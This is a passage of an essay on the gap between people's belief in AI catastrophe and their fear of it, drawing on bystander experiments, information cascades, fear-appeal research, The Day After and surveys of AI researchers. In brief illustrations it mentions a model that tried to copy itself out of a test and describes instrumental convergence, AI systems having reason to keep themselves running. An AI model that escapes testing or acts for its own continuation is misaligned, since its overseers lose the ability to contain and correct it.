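*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes how readily people see bias in others while believing that they themselves see things as they are. A. Nobody, an anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats replies such as "There are too many unknowns" as psychological defence mechanisms rather than logical objections. But there may be too many unknowns, and if every objection is treated as a defence mechanism, none could show that the argument for AI catastrophe is wrong.

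Even a correct guess about someone's motives is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. If a tobacco company pays a scientist to say that smoking is safe, he will say it whether or not it is true, so his statement isn't evidence either way. The evidence that smoking kills came from comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. Similarly, someone who discovers that a calm researcher has a large shareholding, or that a frightened one has a book to sell, should give that person's opinion less weight and go back to the argument.

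People may find it more useful to suspect their own motives than other people's. Kunda describes experiments in which people judged evidence more carefully if they were told, before seeing it, that they would have to justify their conclusions to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference.

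## The herd effect and other people's calm

Someone with no motive to avoid the truth about AI may still stay calm because everyone around them is calm. In this herd effect, people become about as alarmed or as calm as others appear to be.

Suppose ten people at a software company hear over lunch that a new model tried to copy itself out of a test, and all ten go on eating. Asha reasons that her colleagues know more about models than she does and would have stopped eating if it mattered, so she lowers her estimate of the danger. Tom is frightened but says nothing because he doesn't want to look hysterical. If most of the ten are like Tom, and each mistakes the others' silence for calm, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not.

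Neither Asha nor Tom has a belief-fear gap, because Asha's belief has fallen along with her fear and Tom is afraid. To explain the gap, the herd effect would have to lower a person's fear while their stated p(doom) stayed high. Other people's expressions might affect feelings more readily than estimates, much as Mineka's caged monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey. Or a person may say "20%" based on their own reading of the argument, but expect something nearer 3% after allowing for everybody else's calm. Their fear would then fit the lower, unstated figure.

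### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley piped white "smoke" through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In an early post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky gives the rates at which students reported the smoke.

| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students, none in on the experiment | 38% |
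| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If three students had each behaved as lone students did, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time, far more often than the 38% observed. A rate of 38% implies that each student had only about a one-in-seven chance of reporting it. That rate comes from just eight groups, though, three of which reported the smoke. Students in the other five stayed where they were even when the smoke made them cough.

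In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) quotes what the students said afterwards. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and several for smog. Two, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly, and did not seem bothered by this. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. The first person in a group to notice the smoke typically took 20 seconds, whereas half of the lone students noticed it within five. Latané and Darley thought that people in groups kept their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare.

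If the students were telling the truth, other people's calm had changed what they believed, as it did with Asha. They may instead have been embarrassed and made up a reason later. Nobody measured how afraid they were, so the experiment can't show that being around calm people reduces fear in those who still think there is a fire.

Embarrassment probably isn't the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, people heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. Those who thought only they could hear it were more likely to help, and on average reacted in less than a third of the time taken by those who thought four others could hear it too. The others couldn't see them, so they had little reason to feel foolish. Psychologists usually explain this by diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the problem to somebody else. This explains inaction well,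 but not necessarily calm, because someone who leaves AI safety to the experts may still be frightened of AI.

### When bystanders do act

Later research is more encouraging about crowds. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Peter Fischer and his colleagues in which people saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%, so company made almost no difference.

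*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later pooled many such studies. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, the pooled results showed that the presence of others did not make people less likely to help in violent or dangerous emergencies, and could even make them more likely to. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard's study of security camera footage of 219 street disputes in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town, which found that someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* reports that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of recordings from the same three countries.

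The camera figures measure how often at least one person helped, which can rise even if each person becomes less willing to help. If ten bystanders each have a 20% chance of helping, at least one will help 89% of the time. The belief-fear gap is about each person's feelings, so these recordings are weaker evidence about it than Fischer's experiment is.

A large man hitting a woman is also plainly dangerous, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. People look to one another most when they don't know what they are seeing, and the signs of danger from AI are ambiguous, even though the predicted catastrophe is far worse than any street fight. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* describes studies of cinema evacuations in which people who stayed in their seats kept others from leaving. It also cites a finding that experts rely less than untrained people on what others do.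 If that holds for AI, the herd effect should calm the public more than it calms researchers.

### How calm spreads among careful people

People can end up wrongly calm even if nobody is embarrassed and everyone reasons well. Economists call this an information cascade. After seeing enough others act, each newcomer sensibly copies them and sets aside their own information.

Suppose people take turns judging whether a machine is dangerous. Danger and safety start out equally likely. Each person gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then looks alarmed or calm depending on whether danger or safety now seems more likely. If the two seem equally likely, they follow their own signal. Others can see their reaction but not their signal.

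The first two people independently judge the machine safe. Carla comes third, and her own signal is alarming. That signal multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, and each of the two earlier judgements multiplies them by 3/7:

odds of danger = 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/7

Odds of 3 to 7 are a probability of 30%. Carla's signal cancels one of the reassuring judgements but the other remains, so she stays calm even though the only evidence she has seen herself was alarming.

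Dev comes fourth and sees three calm people. But Carla would have looked calm whatever her signal was, since a reassuring one would only have lowered her estimate to about 7%. Dev therefore learns nothing about the machine from her calm, and he is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him. A thousand calm people provide no more evidence than the first two did. If the machine is dangerous, there is still about a 16% chance that everyone ends up calm this way, even though their thousand signals combined would almost certainly have revealed the danger.

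Real people may do worse than Dev by counting each colleague's calm as a separate judgement. If Dev did this, 20 calm colleagues would persuade him that danger was practically impossible, whatever his own signal was.

The example has a weakness as an explanation of calm about AI. Carla stays calm at 30% only because everyone in the example reacts to whichever possibility is more likely, and few people would stay in a building with a 30% chance of being on fire. If people became alarmed at any risk above 10%, the first person would be alarmed even after a reassuring signal, because the risk would still be 30%. Everyone after them would be alarmed too. A cascade of calm therefore requires people to have some reason to tolerate a high risk. With AI they might have one, if showing alarm could end their careers without making them any safer.

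### Privately worried, publicly calm

The best measurements of how badly people misjudge one another's concern come from research on climate change. In 2022, Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber reported on a survey of about 6,000 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, depending on the policy, but on average people guessed that only 37–43% of Americans did. Most also underestimated how many others were concerned about climate change. In 2024, Peter Andre and his colleagues published a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. On average, people guessed that 43% were. People who don't know the answer tend to guess near 50%, which would explain part of the error but not why the average guesses were below 50%.

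In studies published in 2016, Geiger and Janet Swim found that students who were concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly thought that others were unconcerned, mainly because they expected to seem less competent. Their silence would in turn help others keep making the same mistake. Something similar may have happened among the residents of the Norwegian town Norgaard studied.

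These surveys measured concern and support for policies rather than fear, and nobody seems to have measured whether people make the same mistake about fear of AI. A researcher could easily ask the staff of an AI company how afraid they are and how afraid they think a typical colleague is. If there were pluralistic ignorance, their guesses about a colleague would be well below the average fear they reported themselves.

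Coxon's claim that his colleagues "express fear privately" may not describe pluralistic ignorance, because people who confide in one another know about each other's fear. They may only be hiding it from outsiders. Lichtenberg also reports that an open letter in July 2026 urged the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI companies signed it, among them the chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founders of Anthropic. After that, a worried employee could hardly have thought that nobody else was concerned, but might still have thought that nobody else was afraid.

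### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke-filled room to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they mistake this feeling for doubt about the danger.
2. A fire alarm frees them by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Everyone knows it, and everyone knows that everyone else knows it.
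3. Every sign that AGI is close will be open to dispute until AGI actually exists.
4. So nothing will do for AGI what a fire alarm does for a fire.
5. People who wait for such a sign will therefore act too late, if they act at all.

To support the claim about alarms, Yudkowsky points out that most fire alarms are false. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people leave with less hesitation when they hear an alarm. He also suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of AGI by some date imagine that everyone else on Earth also put it at 50% and thought it right to act. If that feels very different, something other than uncertainty about the date was holding them back.

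His case that the signs will stay disputable rests partly on history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If even they couldn't predict their own breakthroughs, outsiders had little chance of doing so. People can also explain away each success by saying that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Some AI researchers had said in effect that they would worry once their own work stopped feeling difficult, but work at the frontier always feels difficult.

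Yudkowsky also expected prestigious heads of AI laboratories to keep dismissing the danger until the end. That prediction now looks wrong, since Amodei runs one and gives a 25% chance that things go very wrong. But informed people still disagree about what the signs mean, as they must if the claim that the signs are disputable is to hold.

### Grace's objections

Grace agrees with about half of the essay but thinks it is wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them to go, then moved quickly. Everybody knows that people often ignore alarms, so an alarm can hardly make it common knowledge that leaving won't be embarrassing.

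Grace thinks alarms mostly help in more ordinary ways. They wake people up, they are unbearably loud, and they let a nervous person point to something other than their own nerves. Some evidence about AI already serves this last purpose. A researcher who would feel silly saying "AI scares me" can cite a survey, which Grace helped run, in which the median machine-learning expert gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This makes it slightly easier to speak up, even without a single event that changes everyone's mind. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to alarms because schools drill them to.

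Grace objects more broadly that societies often act on disputed evidence. Biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA after a few of them had raised concerns, although other scientists opposed them to the end. Several countries banned CFCs after a 1976 report supported the theory that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. She thinks a few people risk embarrassment by voicing concern early, which makes it less embarrassing for the next few, and so concern spreads. She therefore argues that people should ask whether embarrassment has made them too relaxed and correct for it, and that they have options besides acting before they are convinced and waiting to die.

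She also doubts that people in the smoky room were mainly ashamed of fear. She finds it just as hard to do things that wouldn't make her look frightened, such as wearing a cape in public, telling a group heading for one restaurant that another would suit them better, or walking out of a silent room because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window. One of her explanations is that walking out amounts to asking the others to follow, and it is humiliating when they don't. This could be tested by having people say "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way out, which should make leaving easier if she is right and harder if people dread looking afraid.

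The groups may have been right to stay, since there was no fire and people on their own may be too jumpy. Grace also notes that people are often eager to voice fears that their own side shares. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives, which fits Grace's point better than the idea that people are generally ashamed of fear.

*The Lemoine Effect*, a more recent page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, challenges Grace's picture of concern that builds step by step, though it doesn't mention her. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. The page argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and that others rightly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it as the technology improves. If so, early speakers make it harder for later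 ones. Early speakers surely help later ones in some cases and hinder them in others, and neither side has counted how often each happens. Grace is closer to Yudkowsky on timing than she first seems, since she suspects that people will agree to act on AI too late.

### What happened when insiders spoke up

The public alarm from insiders in September 2026 provides a rough test of the herd effect. If people had been calm because everyone else looked calm, that alarm should have led them to act on their own evidence. The cascade example suggests that one insider could be enough, because the calm of a thousand people rested on only two judgements. Suppose an insider whose signals are right 90% of the time tells the whole crowd that the machine is dangerous. Carla's estimate rises from 30% to 79%. People whose own signal was reassuring go from 7% to 41%, so they stay calm. Everyone is then acting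 on their own evidence again.

Coxon's post spread much more widely than similar posts by people leaving AI companies. According to Lichtenberg, it had more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Leike and Sharma were also insiders, as was Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and put the odds of catastrophe at 10–20%, so an insider's alarm was evidently not enough in those cases to prompt the same reaction.

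One difference is that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. They included Hubinger and the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Several current employees are harder to dismiss than one person who has quit. This fits Grace's view that one good comrade makes a big difference. However, his colleagues may have spoken up partly because millions of people were already reading the post.

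Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. They were not a political issue when Hinton resigned, but opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma's post appeared. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict them. This opposition explains why people were ready to hear the worst about AI companies, but it is a poor explanation of fear, since someone angry about an electricity bill can share a post about extinction without being afraid of superintelligence.

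He also considers an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen with true or false claims, and lucky timing may set it off. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Hinton. Only one of about five warnings was a great success, so nobody can say how much of that success was due to his colleagues, the data centres or luck.

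Grace had written that a famous scientist declaring AI a problem would work more like an alarm than any technical advance would, because someone else would have taken responsibility for judging the danger. The spread of the post looks more like this than like a fire alarm. Within about two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz was calling the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty. Saying that AI might kill everyone had become less embarrassing, though people still disagreed about whether it would.

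Those early reactions were mostly words, and a hundred million views don't show how many people were frightened. The insiders who agreed with Coxon were also still in their jobs. A student in the smoky room who announced a one-in-ten chance of fire and then went back to the questionnaire would have left the others unsure what to think. If people judge danger by what others do, Hubinger may have reassured them by staying at work about as much as he alarmed them by what he wrote. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, and look for changes in their lives, such as leaving a job, giving money to a campaign or lying awake.

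## Whether vivid presentation turns belief into fear

If people feel little fear of AI because they cannot picture it killing them, then a realistic enough film or story should frighten them. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly ones about smoking, driving and disease. They have studied messages about nuclear war and climate change much less, and have only just begun to study ones about AI.

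A vivid warning can change what people believe, how afraid they are, what they intend to do, and what they actually do. Suppose a man watches a film in which an AI system designs a virus that kills most people in his home town. Afterwards he may think such a disaster is more likely, feel afraid on the drive home, or decide to write to his member of parliament, though he may never send the letter. He could also be frightened all evening without thinking the disaster any more likely, because he knows the story is invented. Researchers usually measure one or two of these outcomes, and people who quote their results often assume that the others followed.

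### Frightened people with nothing to do

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, some stop paying attention and some become hostile to whoever is warning them. Others forget the message, lose interest in it or decide the danger is small.

The communication researcher Kim Witte later tried to explain when people do this and when they act instead. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* and *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* both outline her extended parallel process model, which she published in 1992. It runs roughly like this:

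1. People ask how bad the danger is and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
2. If it seems serious, they become afraid. They then ask whether anything would prevent the harm and whether they could do it themselves. Witte calls this perceived efficacy.
3. If the answer is yes, they set about removing the danger.
4. If the answer is no, they set about removing the fear.

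Someone who reads about tetanus can book an injection the same day, but someone who reads that superintelligence may kill everyone has no comparable way to protect themselves. They could sign a petition, but if they doubt it would help, as they may well do, Witte's model predicts that they will try to get rid of the fear. If they do so by deciding that the argument is silly, they lose the belief as well, so there is no gap between belief and fear. If they keep their p(doom) but stop dwelling on it, they will look just like the calm people this theory is meant to explain. However, they would have been afraid at first, perhaps only for an evening, and a more vivid message might only make them try harder to suppress the fear.

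### How well frightening messages work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of these ideas. It pooled 248 samples, totaling 27,372 people, from experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that try to scare people into doing something. In each experiment, one group received a more frightening message than the other.

On average, the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means a person who received it would be more persuaded than a person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The effect on fear was much larger, at 1.00 standard deviations, so a person who received the message would be more afraid than one who didn't about 76% of the time. It therefore seems fairly easy to write a message that frightens people,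 at least for a few minutes and about their health. But only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear, and Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that the fear result describes those particular messages, not fear appeals in general.

Some kinds of message worked better than others:

| Message | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Assures people that they can act or that acting will help | 0.43 | 92 |
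| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 154 |
| Stresses how bad the harm is and that it could happen to the reader | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses only how bad the harm is | 0.23 | 125 |
| Asks for something people do once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asks for something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 166 |

Assurance roughly doubled the effect, as Witte would expect. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, a threatening message did not change the intentions of 277 people who received no assurance, but it raised the intentions of 278 people who did receive it by 0.81. A warning about AI extinction tends to be at the weak end of this table, because it describes enormous harm and usually gives the reader nothing definite to do.

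In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, which could easily be chance). This counts against Janis and Feshbach's worry that too much fear drives people away, but it also suggests that campaigners gain little by making an AI scenario more gruesome.

### Whether frightening messages backfire

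Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear appeals made things worse and found none. Even messages without any assurance had a positive effect on average. That contradicts a strong reading of Witte's model, under which frightening people who feel helpless should make them less likely to act.

However, an average can hide groups that moved in opposite directions. In Janis and Feshbach's 1954 follow-up, a frightening message had a clearly negative effect on 51 anxious people (−0.68) and hardly any on 80 less anxious ones (−0.14). In a 1965 experiment, threatening the listener's family made the message more persuasive (0.84), threatening the listener made it less so (−0.52), and threatening the nation made no difference. Each group in the 1965 experiment had fewer than 30 people, so its numbers are very rough. Still, it would be worth repeating with warnings about AI, since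 anyone warning about extinction has to choose between talking about humanity and talking about the reader's children.

*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a more recent backfire, in which Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues showed people pictures of children sick with diseases that vaccines prevent. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. This result is about belief, so it doesn't show that the pictures failed to frighten people.

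There is much less evidence about action than about attitudes. *Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), reports that only six studies had varied both threat and efficacy properly and then measured what people did. In those studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In it, Sato and Takasaki found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

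Part of the trouble may be that fear does not make clear what to do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites Schwarz and Clore's point that frightened people might sell their shares, check the weather forecast or run, and that their fear alone does not determine which. A frightened AI researcher might resign, work longer hours on safety or consider buying rural property.

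Nearly all of this research is about health, where the danger is familiar and the advice is usually sound. Only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was similar, at 0.24, but the true average could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.45.

### *The Day After*

The 1983 broadcast of *The Day After* is about the best natural test of what happens when a country sees a catastrophe it had mostly thought of in the abstract. The film, a drama about a nuclear attack on American civilians, aired on the American network ABC late that year to an estimated audience of between just over 80 million and 100 million. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith) describes it as more vivid than earlier films about nuclear war, and Overpeck (2012) describes the weeks of news coverage it produced.

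Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. The second time, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and felt less able to do anything to prevent one. Fewer wanted to survive one. Their feelings about nuclear war had also shifted towards what the researchers call "passive" reactions. The researchers describe the overall response as depressive, which sounds closer to gloom than to fear.

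People nevertheless became more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This fits poorly with Witte's model, which implies that people who feel less able to prevent a disaster will be less inclined to try. Steyaert (1985) had predicted that viewers would be less inclined to act, because the film would frighten them without showing them any way to remove the threat.

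Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it. If they are right, many people reacted less to vivid images than to weeks of hearing other people discuss nuclear war, which would be closer to a herd effect. Other news during those weeks could also have contributed.

Researchers who telephoned people across the country before and after the broadcast that night found much less. *The Day After* did not transform views about weapons or nuclear war, according to *Before and after the day after*. The same team tracked messages to Congress, the White House, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, whose arms policy many had expected it to damage.

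The two studies are compatible if people meant to act and then didn't. The difference between intending and acting matters for AI because *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites Schofield and Pavelchak, who measured intentions, as evidence that the film mobilised the public.

There is also direct evidence that the film was less upsetting than its reputation suggests. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a random telephone survey of parents the night after the broadcast. Older children had been more upset than younger ones, probably because they understood more of the film, but it was "not very upsetting overall". However, parents may miss much of what their children feel.

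None of these researchers followed people for long, so nobody knows how quickly the gloom wore off. The closest evidence comes from polling reviewed by Powell, in which the sense that nuclear war was imminent had been fading since 1982 and the film did not revive it.

### Sharing a warning and doing the work

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared intention with effort on a far larger scale. It tested 11 ways of motivating people about climate change on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

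One of the 11 messages was deliberately bleak. It told readers that if they were mainly worried about starving polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. Readers reported how scared, anxious, helpless and hopeful they felt before and after reading it. The comparison with the other messages, however, used four outcomes that did not include fear: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact about meat and dairy on social media, and work on a tedious task.

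For the task, participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree for each page completed, up to eight, and people could stop whenever they liked.

The bleak message increased sharing the most, by 12.1% compared with the *Great Expectations* group, but its readers planted fewer trees. It also appeared to lower support for climate policies among people who had been sceptical or unsure about climate change, although some of these sceptics became more willing to share.

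Witte's model predicts that participants would plant more trees, since they had just become alarmed and had an easy way to help that certainly worked. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a tree may have seemed futile next to the disaster participants had just read about. Another possible explanation is that the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, leaving people with less patience to search for numbers. Some of the reductions remained when the researchers adjusted for time, so the two explanations could both be partly right. When asked to forecast the effects on tree planting, academics did no better than the public, and neither group was accurate.

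Coxon's post got a hundred million views, which is the sort of reaction these results would predict. Alarming news about AI should spread widely, but we can infer little from its spread about how many people will give up an evening for the cause.

### Tests with AI

The biggest experiments on AI, from the University of Zurich, found no sign that worry about extinction crowds out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three of these experiments in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would all sound alike.

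In the first experiment, these headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 on the same scale, but the effect on a ten-point scale was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. So reading five headlines shifts belief a little, though five headlines are hardly vivid and people answered immediately after reading them.

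An evening with a persuasive speaker had a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher there who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Among the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

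That jump looks bigger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. They also had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes disaster more likely.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. We would expect this if people were responding to arguments that the experts already knew, although newcomers may also be more eager to please. The roughly 180 people in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, only half of them are in the results, and the speaker helped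 to analyse the survey. The survey is still decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise a willing audience's p(doom) by several points that evening.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to campaign for AI regulation, tested which messages would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. One of the more story-like messages, about an AI therapist who made somebody doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the overall result for the mental health theme. The researchers concluded that a message's subject mattered more than how vividly it was presented.

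A method like this can only rank messages against one another. The extinction message could rank last because it didn't move people, because they didn't believe it, or because it frightened them but they saw no use in a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues favour an explanation from terror management theory, that people recoil from reminders of death. That theory has done poorly in replications, and in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that mentioned death did not follow the pattern it predicts.

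Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after press reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Reports of real, particular deaths seem to have prompted searches when open letters had not. But the reports were also new evidence of harm, so the rise doesn't show that vividness alone made the difference.

Stories help people imagine what could go wrong. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who had read no story mostly named damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Their answers were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over five kinds of harm, compared with nearly eight for people who read a story and 13 for people who also discussed one. If calm people lack mental images of an AI disaster, this suggests stories could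 supply some. But those images might not frighten them, and the harms in this study were far milder than extinction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes an experiment that randomly gave AI experts one of four readings, including a sober summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen for its emotional force. But the two writers also make different claims and have different reputations, so an expert who was more alarmed by Aschenbrenner might have found him more convincing rather than more vivid. Describing AI as if it had a mind of its own might also make the danger vivid, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the effect of doing so still needs testing.

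The table sets out what the three main AI studies reveal about each outcome.

| Study | Belief | Fear | Intention | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rose slightly | Asked about feelings towards AI, but the article gives no result | Asked about backing a petition, but the article gives no result | Offered a petition to sign, but the article gives no result |
| Kestin and Soares | Rose, mostly among newcomers | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
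| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not asked | Not asked | Extinction ranked last of six themes | Not measured |

No published study seems to have measured whether a vivid account of AI catastrophe makes people more afraid. A higher p(doom) is not in itself a sign of fear. The Harvard audience may or may not have left afraid. If their estimates rose but their fear did not, the event widened the gap between belief and fear.

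The health experiments give some reason to expect that a well-made film about AI would frighten people for an evening, while *The Day After* gives some reason to expect gloom instead. The best evidence about lasting fear of AI is still anecdotal. For example, one forum writer had accepted the argument for years before becoming afraid on learning of the attack on Hugging Face. That writer was responding to a real event, so the example doesn't show that a film could have the same effect.

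## Calm among people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk usually know the argument for catastrophe in detail, so unfamiliarity can't explain their calm. They are a small minority of AI researchers, though. Most AI researchers build or study ordinary systems, and surveys suggest that many have barely come across the argument.

### What AI researchers estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of the field, from October 2023. The team emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those reached. Some respondents answered one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

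| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

On these questions and a broader one about "extremely bad" outcomes, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not unusual in his field, although it covers only a single decade.

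People asked about extinction from losing control of AI (the middle row) gave a higher median than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. But losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Similarly, travellers offered more for insurance against terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. Many of these estimates probably depend on what the wording brought to mind. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. AI researchers are presumably more consistent with numbers. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

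About 68% of respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone who expects AI to go well but sees a small chance of disaster has no obvious reason to be terrified.

Many experts don't know the argument well enough to have accepted or rejected it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 experts, about 10% of those he invited. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to keep themselves running. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Reading about the danger may worry people, or worried people may read more about it. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers,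 and most of those came from one fellowship.

People who lead work on existential risk give much higher estimates. Among 59 of them surveyed before a meeting in February 2026, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and nine put it at 70% or more. The organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and some attendees pointed out that disempowerment need not mean death. Even so, this group's calm most needs explaining, and nobody asked them how afraid they were.

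Researchers may also have become more willing to slow AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions differ, though, and neither was about fear.

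### One worry or a probability

Researchers rarely mention existential risk when they can name only one worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 with the question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%).

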